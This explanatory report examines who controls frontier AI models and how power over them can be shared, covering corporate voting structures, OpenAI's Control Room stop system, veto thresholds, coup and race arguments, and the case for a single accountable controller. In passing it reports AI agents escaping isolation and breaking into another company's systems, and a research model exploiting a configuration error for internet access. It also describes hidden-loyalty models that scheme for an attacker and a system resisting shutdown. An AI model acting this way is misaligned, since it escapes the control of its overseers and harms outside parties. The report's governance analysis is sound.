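# Shared control over AI: how institutions and system design can divide power

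## What control over an AI system consists of, and who has it now

Shared control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that several parties hold power over an AI system and none of them can direct it alone. A party can be a government, a company, a board or any other body with a way of reaching decisions. The parties can share power through institutions, such as votes, treaties and vetoes. Engineers can also design the system to divide power, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that no single holder can unlock the model.

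The question matters in practice because a small number of companies, known in the field as frontier companies, build the most capable models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. People disagree about whether these companies should share their power and with whom, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a clear idea of what that power consists of.

### Control, ownership and access

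Control over an AI system is the ability to decide whether and how to train it, run it, instruct it, change it or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town that could not direct any AI system might still be in control of its food supply. The paper's observations that control is always relative to somebody and exists at different levels also apply to the narrower definition. For example, a company's directors may have lost track of one experiment but still decide what the company releases.

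In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to get something done, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Control over an AI system is primarily "power to", but it becomes "power over" people when many of them depend on the system. On Lazar's account, a company that makes its chatbot refuse certain requests is governing its users. He also distinguishes groups, which have some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates, which have none. Meta is a group, while Facebook's users are an aggregate. This matters for any plan to share control with "the public", because an aggregate can't give an order until someone creates a procedure for doing so.

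Ownership is a different thing again. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, which it wrote for a planned sale of shares to the public, divides its common stock into five classes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe the terms:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
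| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust is a body of independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its one share and the founders' one share together carry enough votes to decide most questions, but neither entitles its holder to any profits. Class A shareholders have a claim on the profits but hold a minority of the votes. The public holds less than 49.9% of the vote because the founders also own more than 240 million class A shares each.

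Assessors can have access to an AI company's work without having control over it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four outside organisations that would examine the company's safety work from the inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring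 OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The critics have a point about what the assessors can find out, but even an assessor who could read every message in the company would need somebody else to act on its findings.

### The decisions, one by one

Whoever controls training decides what goes into a model and when training starts, pauses and resumes. OpenAI makes all these decisions for its own models. In September 2026 one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety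 cases for frontier AI training* that nobody should continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) without structured safety documentation, and it is writing the framework for that documentation itself.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that the system has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so all the later decisions depend on who holds the weights. Frontier companies generally keep the weights of their best models private. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall the copies, and passes most of the remaining decisions to whoever downloads them.

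Running a model involves several choices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, use inside the company and release to outsiders as separate stages with separate safeguards. A company can approve one stage and refuse the next. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to some 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, grants that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm made such a large decision by itself. Firms other than the developer can also run a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which offer them to end users.

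Users give most of the instructions, within limits that the developer sets. The developer also decides on updates, and users have very little say in them. Stanger complains that firms revise the rules unilaterally and that users cannot take months of conversations to a rival. She argues that running the computation on the user's own laptop does not solve this if the vendor still writes the software's permissions and can rewrite them. That seems right, but she is less convincing when she writes that the same firm also owns the infrastructure on which its model runs. Her own article mentions a laboratory that has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider, and a provider that rents computers to a company could physically switch them off.

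### Who may stop a model, and who is able to

Control over an AI system has an institutional layer and a technical layer. The institutional layer consists of the laws, contracts, votes and offices that determine who may decide. The technical layer consists of the keys, hardware, software and system structure that determine who is able to act. Suppose a company's directors vote to shut down a model. The model keeps producing output until somebody with the right credentials cuts it off. If the engineer on duty refuses, the directors cannot stop the model, even though they have the right to. The engineer could also have stopped it before the vote without asking anyone.

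OpenAI has tried to make orders to stop AI jobs take effect faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of that name, which the company announced in November 2026 and which covers the models in its research infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room, and a job that involves AI agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. After someone ends the job, the engine starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the engine reuses stored answers to these checks for short periods to cope with the volume of requests.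 If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. The system does not cover models that serve customers, which OpenAI has other means of taking down.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin when the instruction arrives. Before that, somebody has to notice a problem and decide to intervene. OpenAI has released no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. Even if the system works as described, a director without a login has to rely on someone else to operate it.

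Technical controls can also fail to stop AI agents from doing things they have no permission to do. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep a set of AI agents isolated from the internet during a security test. The agents got around the restrictions and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission.

### Thresholds and vetoes

A threshold rule, written k-of-n, lets an action go ahead when at least k of n parties agree. Any n − k + 1 parties can block the action by refusing, because fewer than k are then left to agree. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three parties can block. Under 7-of-7, each party has a veto, meaning it can block on its own an action that the others want. Under 1-of-7, any party can act alone and the other six cannot prevent it.

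A detail as small as a vacant seat can change how such a rule works. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the company's board as of 7 October, before any listing. The trust could elect directors to four of the seven seats, a majority, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, had the deciding vote in a tie.

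The trust's influence is indirect. NDTV Profit notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a model against management's wishes, the trust would have to replace directors, the new board would have to vote, and an employee would have to carry out the order. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the structure in the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

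Different people can hold the power to make an AI system act and the power to stop it, and a rule that suits one power can be bad for the other. A veto works well for blocking something that has not happened yet. Once a model is running, however, it continues without a new decision, and stopping it requires enough votes. A government with a veto over a model's release may therefore have no way to withdraw it a month later. Requiring unanimity makes stopping even harder, because if seven parties must all agree to a shutdown, any one of them can keep the system running.

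Parties can avoid this problem by setting two thresholds, say five of seven to start and two of seven to stop. Control Room has a roughly similar arrangement, in which a job with AI agents needs an approved safety case to begin, but a researcher or a monitoring system can end it. Parties can also arrange for a system to stop by default unless they renew it. Stanger proposes small AI systems for libraries and local communities, each with a fixed term. In her example, the charter runs for three years and the system is retired unless the board votes to renew it. A party that can block the renewal can stop the system, but it may have to wait up to three years.

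### One party or several, one system or several

So far there has been one system in view. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, treat the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which humans hand a task to a machine, and sort the cases by counting both sides, humans first:

- In single/single delegation, one person or institution directs one AI system.
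- In single/multi delegation, one party directs many systems, as when a company runs a large number of research agents.
- In multi/single delegation, several parties direct one system.
- In multi/multi delegation, several parties direct several systems.

An institution counts as a single party if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger do not specify when an institution meets this condition. OpenAI, for example, may look like one party to a government but like several to its own directors.

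Shared control in the strict sense is the multi/single case, in which several people or institutions control one AI system. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" lists "shareable execution control" among its research directions for this case. The multi/multi case, with several controllers and several systems, may or may not involve shared control. Six companies that each run their own models fit it, and so do six governments that jointly run a fleet of models, but only the governments share control. The paper also uses "control" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the human ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when understanding the system and instructing it have both failed, for example by shutting it down or dismantling it.

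Most safety research at the time dealt with single/single delegation, in which one party delegates to one AI system. Critch and Krueger doubted that this would remain the typical case. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after one party can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will have reasons to seek a share of control over it or to build their own. They expected outsiders to want a say because the system matters so much, and thought its creators might disagree over how to use it. They also expected copies to make money and rivals to imitate what they see. The prediction that others would build their own systems has come true, with several companies now building comparable models. The record on shared control is mixed, since many parties have asked for a share of control over frontier models but few have got one.

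### Who decides what in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the frontier companies still decide how their own models are trained, released, updated and shut down, though they have set up internal checks. At OpenAI, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company handles risk. Christiano, a safety researcher who joined that committee in September, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee.

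The US Commerce Department decides which advanced AI chips Nvidia, the leading maker, may sell to China, and either the department or the company can hold up a sale. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, its model among those approved. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule addressing a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia will also require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

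Even here, people without formal powers can influence who is in control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. President Trump and Vice President Vance, neither of whom has a vote on the board, pressed the directors, and Huang was back in office by 23 November.

The US government has less formal power over AI models than over chips. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary and includes no authority to approve or block a launch. China's internet regulator, by contrast, reviews models before their public release, although Stanger writes that it negotiates the real terms in private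 with a handful of large firms.

American law may change. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", and no court has yet ruled on the claim. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. A group of business leaders is asking for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The US government currently relies on an accord it reached with the AI industry on 29 September. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials met six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, and an independent committee of its board should meet by 31 January 2027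 to review whether the company has complied (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

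## The case for sharing control

There are four main arguments for making the frontier companies share their control over AI. One is that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. The others concern races between developers, reckless decisions, and the authority people should have over whatever governs them.

An argument against leaving one party in sole control may support outside oversight rather than shared control. Under oversight, one party decides, and others inspect its decisions, publicise them or seek penalties afterwards. For example, a regulator that examines a model and publishes a report is an overseer. If the company needs the regulator's agreement to release the model, the regulator has a veto and so shares control over the release.

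### Seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument about seizure of power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research institute for AI strategy. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many other people to cooperate.
2. Advanced AI could do the work of those people, and a few individuals could gain control of it.
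3. Those individuals could not use it for a coup if other parties had to agree first.
4. Therefore several parties should share control over such AI.

To seize power, a coup plotter needs active help from some people and passivity from the rest. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each officer watches what the others seem to be doing and tries to end up on the winning side. A general with a tenth of the army can succeed by occupying important buildings, announcing over the radio that the senior command supports him, and intimidating the commanders who might contradict him. Officers who prefer the old government stay quiet because they can't tell how many of their colleagues feel the same. After the coup, the plotter also needs the country to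 keep working. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

The report names three ways in which AI could remove this need for other people. One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, civil servants can delay or leak it, and workers can strike. A leader who had replaced them with obedient AI systems would face none of this resistance. The buyers of such systems need not be planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

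AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the sophisticated form as a model that schemes for an attacker in a wide range of situations, without needing a specific trigger. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on, until armies and ministries were using models that secretly served him. The plot would need no help from people in those institutions, who would not know about it. Davidson thinks it might succeed with a tenth of a country's military AI systems, if the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

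Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could hack the state's military robots or secretly develop their own weapons. A secret weapons programme normally employs many engineers, any of whom might report it, but AI systems could do their jobs. Forethought expected access to narrow as rising costs reduced the number of companies developing AI. Inside each company, executives could demand unrestricted use of the best models while AI replaced the research staff.

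All this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when the report came out, and no country has robots that could fully replace its soldiers. Military coups are also rare in mature democracies, although more than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Davidson thinks it is more likely that elected leaders will gradually dismantle the checks on their power, as in Venezuela. In December 2025 Hadshar told the interviewer Qureshi that gradual changes might concentrate power as much as deliberate attempts to seize it. A rule that blocks a coup may do little about gradual changes, because nobody ever proposes a single decisive step that the rule could stop.

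The report recommends several remedies. Some divide control, while others only help outsiders to see what is happening:

| Risk | Remedies that divide control | Remedies that provide oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Several senior officials approve orders to large groups of military AI systems; a court may veto them | Independent groups test how the systems respond to illegal orders |
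| Hidden loyalties | Different teams control different stages of development | Auditors examine the model, its training data and the code |
| Exclusive access | Several people approve any use of a model without safeguards; governments can veto especially dangerous projects | Companies tell legislators and auditors what their models can do and who is using them |

Forethought also wants companies to give several outside bodies access to their strongest models. This differs from sharing control, because each body may be able to act alone. If any one of ten bodies can run a powerful hacking model without anyone's approval (a 1-of-10 rule), the arrangement prevents a coup only if the other nine can defend themselves against the one that attempts it.

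Oversight alone is a weak protection against coups. An auditor can report a plot, but punishment comes from courts and police, and the plotters control both after a successful coup, so someone must be able to stop them beforehand. This argument supports shared control over a short list of actions, such as commanding large automated forces, altering the training of a frontier model or running one without safeguards. It does not support requiring a committee to approve every new chatbot feature. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that other powerful people would resist and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would not try unless they saw an easy chance.

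### How Mythos changed the argument

Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release, made part of this less hypothetical. It could find and exploit software flaws that nobody had discovered. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, earlier than planned because of a leak, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to companies that run critical infrastructure, which could then repair their systems before attackers got anything similar.

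Even without robot armies, a small group with a model like Mythos might aid a coup by disabling a country's communications at a critical moment. If Singh is right that coups depend on what officers believe about one another, controlling their messages for a few hours could help plotters more than several battalions would. Still, breaking into a network doesn't make soldiers obey. Mythos is much stronger evidence that a few people could cause serious disruption than that they could govern afterwards.

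Mythos also raised the question of who should hand out access. Forethought had recommended that AI with strong hacking abilities go first to the people who secure critical systems, and Anthropic did roughly that. But Anthropic chose the recipients, so a single company decided who could prepare and who had to wait. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts how the US government then intervened. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Three days later Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards, and the White House imposed export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so hard to comply with that it withdrew both models from everyone, though it was releasing a new version of Fable by September. Anthropic and then the government had decided who could use the model, and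 neither needed the consent of the people it shut out.

The Stimson Center recommends better cyber defences and continued support for models with published weights, but it does not conclude that more parties should decide about access. One researcher estimates that models with published weights are only six to nine months behind the best private ones. If that estimate is right, exclusive access to a given capability lasts less than a year. Better defences would help whether or not anyone agreed to share control. But they take time to build, and Forethought feared that a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage once AI systems were doing the AI research.

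### Races between developers

Critch and Krueger list unsafe development races as one of the social conditions that could lead to an AI catastrophe, and see shared control as a way to avoid such races. The premises are that developers race because the winner will control the technology alone, and that racing makes them neglect safety. If rivals could share control of one system, they would lose less by coming second and have less reason to hurry.

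An invented example shows how this works. Two companies are equally close to building a system worth 100 to whoever controls it. A company that skips its safety tests is certain to beat a careful rival, but runs a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both skip the tests, each has an even chance of finishing first and the risk of disaster is again 20%. On average they can expect the following:

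| | Winner has sole control | Companies share control equally |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One hurries | 80 for that company, 0 for the other | 40 each |
| Both hurry | 40 each | 40 each |

If the winner gets sole control, each company does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry, and they end up with 40 each instead of 50. Under shared control, neither gains by hurrying.

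The companies must also expect the agreement to hold after one of them wins. If the probability that it holds is p, a company that hurries while its rival is careful can expect 0.8 × (50p + 100(1 − p)), or 80 − 40p. This is more than 50 unless p is at least 75%, so with these figures an agreement that has only an even chance of holding does not stop the race. The argument therefore depends on enforcement, because a winner that has the weights and enough computing power can run the system by itself whatever it promised.

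A regulator could end the same race by requiring both companies to do the tests. If both are in one country, this is simpler than joint control, and the argument supports only oversight. No regulator has that authority over both American and Chinese developers, so the case for sharing control is stronger between states than between companies.

Preventing races and preventing coups can require opposite measures. Forethought concedes that merging rival AI projects into one could reduce racing, allow more spending on safety and protect the model weights better. But it advises against a single project unless other risks make one necessary, because nobody outside the project would be skilled enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. The government and the armed forces would also depend on one source of AI, and Forethought would prefer them to buy from several. A joint project could address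 both concerns, but only if its members could actually block one another.

### Gambles with everyone's safety

A party with sole control may take a risk that nearly everyone else would refuse, perhaps because it is unusually optimistic or especially eager to be first. Critch and Krueger argue that sharing control would limit such gambles. Each party with a say has its own reason to take seriously a danger that threatens everyone, and the others will not agree to a plan that appeals only to one party's peculiar judgement.

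Adding decision-makers makes a disaster less likely only when they need each other's consent. Suppose that each of three developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous training run to be safe, and that their mistakes are independent. If one developer controls the only system, the chance that the run goes ahead is 10%. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if each has its own system and can start without the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%.

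Independence is a demanding requirement. If three boards have all read the same company's test results, they are likely to make the same mistake, so requiring all three to agree adds very little. To be an effective check, the other parties need their own experts and enough access to reach their own conclusions.

The argument also assumes that everyone shares the danger. This is true of human extinction, but many risks are less evenly spread. A model might help attackers break into hospital computers in countries that have no seat on the board and little money for defence. The board's members could all approve its release because most of the harm would fall on others. Even when everyone does share the danger, requiring agreement will block some risks that are worth taking.

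In *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher rejects the idea of relying on one controller with good judgement, whether that is a government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI system. The researcher credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been exceptionally good or intelligent. This is a good reason to distrust plans that depend on one party's character, but a less clear argument for sharing control over each decision, because American presidents make many decisions alone and answer to Congress and the courts later.

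Holding a developer accountable afterward does not protect against the gravest risks, because a fine does not deter a company that expects either to succeed or to be destroyed along with everyone else. At least one party that does not share the developer's enthusiasm has to be able to block a project in advance. A regulator with a veto over dangerous training runs would be enough, even if it had no say in the company's ordinary business.

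### Legitimacy

Lazar's argument does not depend on anything going wrong. He holds that when some people have power over others, this counts against individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even if they use the power well. They can fully answer these objections only if they pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide. His point about authority leads to an argument for changing who controls AI:

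1. The more important an institution is in people's lives, the more important it is that authority over it comes from them.
2. AI systems increasingly shape what people know and which options they have.
3. The companies that control these systems have no authority from the people affected.
4. Therefore those people should have authority over the systems.

One of Lazar's examples is the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which worked well only with a method that Apple and Google had developed. The method kept the data decentralised, which protected privacy but meant that health workers could not use the data in their own contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether this was the right balance, but he argues that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have decided it, rather than two companies.

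Someone who can easily switch to another chatbot accepts a company's authority by choosing its product, but that doesn't justify the company's authority over people who never chose the product. Northpointe, another of Lazar's examples, sold American courts software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The courts were the customers, but the chief executive's choice between definitions of fairness could affect thousands of defendants' cases.

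The argument shows that control needs authorisation, not that several parties should share it. A single body, such as a public health authority, can be authorised. An elected government that controlled AI alone, subject to courts and elections, might meet Lazar's standard. Six companies that ran a system together by fair votes would fail it if the people affected had authorised none of them.

Control must be shared when no single body has authority from everyone affected. American voters can authorise their government to regulate an American model, but they can't give it that authority on behalf of the model's users in India. The Stimson Center notes that the June restrictions on foreign nationals showed other countries how easily the United States could cut them off. Those countries have a claim, on grounds of legitimacy, to a say in such decisions. It is harder to settle how large their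 share should be, because the argument provides no way to weigh one affected population against another.

### Collusion among the parties that share control

Sharing control does not protect outsiders if the parties act together against them. Suppose that five executives must all approve any use of a powerful model. Four of them can stop the fifth from using it to seize power, but the rule does not stop all five from doing so together. They also would not need the thousands of soldiers and officials whose refusal might once have stopped them. Requiring the consent of five people replaces only a tiny part of the cooperation that AI would make unnecessary.

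Collusion is a problem for the other arguments too. Rivals who end a race by joining forces may use their position to keep newcomers out. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an academic who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, proposes turning Project Glasswing into an independent body with binding powers over the whole industry. It also warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel, in which competitors would need licences that Anthropic and other established companies had reasons to refuse. It recommends that the body have its own board and funding, and that regulators, insurers or courts back its judgements. One precedent it cites is the American nuclear industry, where every utility joined a common safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident. Safety improved markedly, although the industry then stagnated for decades.

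The protection that shared control offers depends partly on who the parties are and what voting rule they use. Five executives with shares in the same company have more to gain from conspiring than a group that includes political opponents. Forethought suggests that when AI for political strategy is too dangerous to publish, its users should include employees, auditors, all the political parties and foreign governments. Under a k-of-n rule, conspirators need k members, so one honest member can stop them if the rule requires unanimity. Developers might add some protection by designing AI systems to preserve a balance of power.

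Adding parties can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, traced the development and use of six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that both centralised and fragmented systems could contribute to authoritarian rule. Executive authorities, especially military and security institutions, often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. Fragmented systems spread accountability among so many participants that abuses could become entrenched. Members of a joint body could likewise blame one another for a decision they had all approved. Shared control therefore also needs an outside overseer who can find out how each member voted and publish the results.

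## The case for one accountable controller under outside oversight

Someone can worry about coups, races and reckless decisions and still think one party should run a powerful AI system, provided outsiders can see what that party does and penalise it for wrongdoing. Supporters disagree about who the party should be. Some want a national project under the government. Others would leave each model with the company that built it and have outsiders inspect the company's work.

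### What a single controller can do

A controller with no close rival can pause development without being overtaken. If a company halts training for six months to study a problem, its competitors spend those months catching up, so its managers have a reason to keep the halt short or never begin it. The companies could agree to slow down together, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A national project that had replaced the companies could slow down without any domestic agreement, but it would still face pressure from foreign rivals. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a state that slows its AI development alone may fall behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint requires states to verify one another's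 compliance.

A single controller may also have fewer copies of the weights to guard. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading published models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once thieves have a copy, nobody can prove to another government that every copy is gone. To use invented numbers, if each developer had a 2% chance each year of losing its weights to thieves, the chance that at least one of five developers lost them would be nearly 10%, assuming their models were equally good and their security failed independently.

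This advantage disappears if a single project attracts much heavier attacks, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests it might. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) In the example above, a single project with a 10% risk of theft would be no safer than the five companies. The paper also notes that fewer AI systems does not necessarily mean fewer components to secure, and that the government could help several companies with security instead of merging them.

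In an emergency, a single controller can act without calling a meeting. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. A committee that needed a day to assemble five of its seven members would be little use against that. Critch and Krueger also imagine a committee member who suspects that an AI system is dangerous but hesitates to propose a shutdown, because the other members may refuse and the system may learn of the proposal and make itself harder to shut down. But they also suggest letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown alone, which would be as fast as having one controller. Speed is therefore a better argument for central control over other actions, such as using a model to defend a network under attack.

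One controller is also easier to blame than several. Critch and Krueger accept that involving more groups can diffuse responsibility, even for problems that everyone knows about. By contrast, when California sued OpenAI, it could easily identify the defendant.

Some of these advantages are compatible with shared control. A safe pause and a small number of copies depend on having a single project, which six governments could run together. Speed and clear blame depend on having a single decision-maker. A company with several competitors can act quickly and take the blame, but it still has trouble pausing, so the case for company control can't rest on safe pausing.

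### A national project

The idea that divided authority is dangerous is much older than AI. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, cites Thomas Hobbes, who thought peace required an undivided sovereign. In *Leviathan* he compared corporations that exercised independent judgement to worms in a man's entrails. Supporters of a "Manhattan Project for AI" can make a more moderate argument, that a technology that affects national security so much belongs with an elected government, which voters can remove, rather than with companies they never chose.

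A national project could also give the government a monopoly only on pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Private companies would then adapt the model and compete to sell it, so the government could not charge monopoly prices for the finished products. But the people in charge of pre-training would still have the weights, and with enough computing power they could do the companies' work themselves, so the restriction to pre-training would last only as long as someone enforced it.

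Forethought thinks it is very unclear whether one Western project would be better than several, but tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. Much also depends on how China responds. If China sped up its own work, a single American project would intensify the international race even though it ended the domestic one, and it might never be able to take the pause that was supposed to justify it.

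### Control by the developer

Amodei defends the company version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He argues that the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers train a model, which safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well can also lead its rivals to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

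Another argument for leaving decisions to developers is that, after training a model and watching it work for months, they usually know more about it than a committee of outsiders would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions about complicated trade-offs. But developers are also likely to judge their own products favorably, so this is a better argument for letting them make daily decisions than for giving them the final say.

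Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic, by racing to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), encourages its rivals to do the same. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety practices woefully inadequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to entrusting the remedy to him, since his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's stories about recruits make it plausible that companies copy one another's less burdensome practices, but they are much weaker evidence that a company will copy a practice that would make it lose the lead.

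### Four hazards of governing together

Critch and Krueger want to make it easier for institutions to govern AI together, but they warn that too much collaboration, or the wrong kind, can cause fragility, interference, collusion and groupthink.

Fragility arises when institutions depend on one another. If three companies run a model jointly and each supplies a part the others cannot replace, one bankruptcy could halt the work of all three. Interference occurs when their operations affect one another in ways nobody expected. One partner might retrain a shared model to refuse every request involving hacking, without knowing that another partner was using it to test hospital networks for weaknesses.

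Partners that collude gain too much power over everyone else, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the proposal to end races by sharing control may be hard to carry out within the letter and spirit of those laws. Collaboration can also affect groupthink, in which people's beliefs bend to fit their group's consensus. It can reduce groupthink by exposing each institution's staff to outside views, but it can make groupthink worse if the institutions begin to see themselves as one large group.

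A single controller has no partners to interfere with or collude with. It is not obviously less prone to groupthink, because few employees have a reason to dissent when they share a culture and own the company's stock. It is also no less fragile, because if a whole country depends on one project, a failure there affects everyone. These hazards are good reasons to keep joint arrangements simple and to include members who disagree, but only the risk of interference clearly favours a single controller.

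Critch and Krueger recommend learning from organisations that have run hazardous technology with very few accidents, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. An aircraft carrier has one captain, which a supporter of central control could cite. But its crew operates familiar equipment and repeatedly practises the same manoeuvres, whereas AI developers regularly run systems unlike any that came before.

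The Cosmos Institute's essay makes a different objection to dispersing power, directed at the proposal to replace large corporate models with small ones that communities own and run. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set standards so that the models could work together, settle disputes over data, and stop richer companies from driving the communities' models out of the market. The essay argues that communities could not do all this by voluntary agreement, because they lack the money, technical capacity and legal authority.

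This shows that dispersed power needs a coordinator, but the coordinator doesn't have to control everything. The essay argues for many overlapping institutions, with states handling a few problems such as the security of frontier model weights. One example is the water tribunal of Valencia in Spain, which has met every Thursday for at least five centuries. Local farmers' associations divide the water in each canal, and the tribunal settles disputes between communities without running the canals.

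### What the overseers of late 2026 can compel

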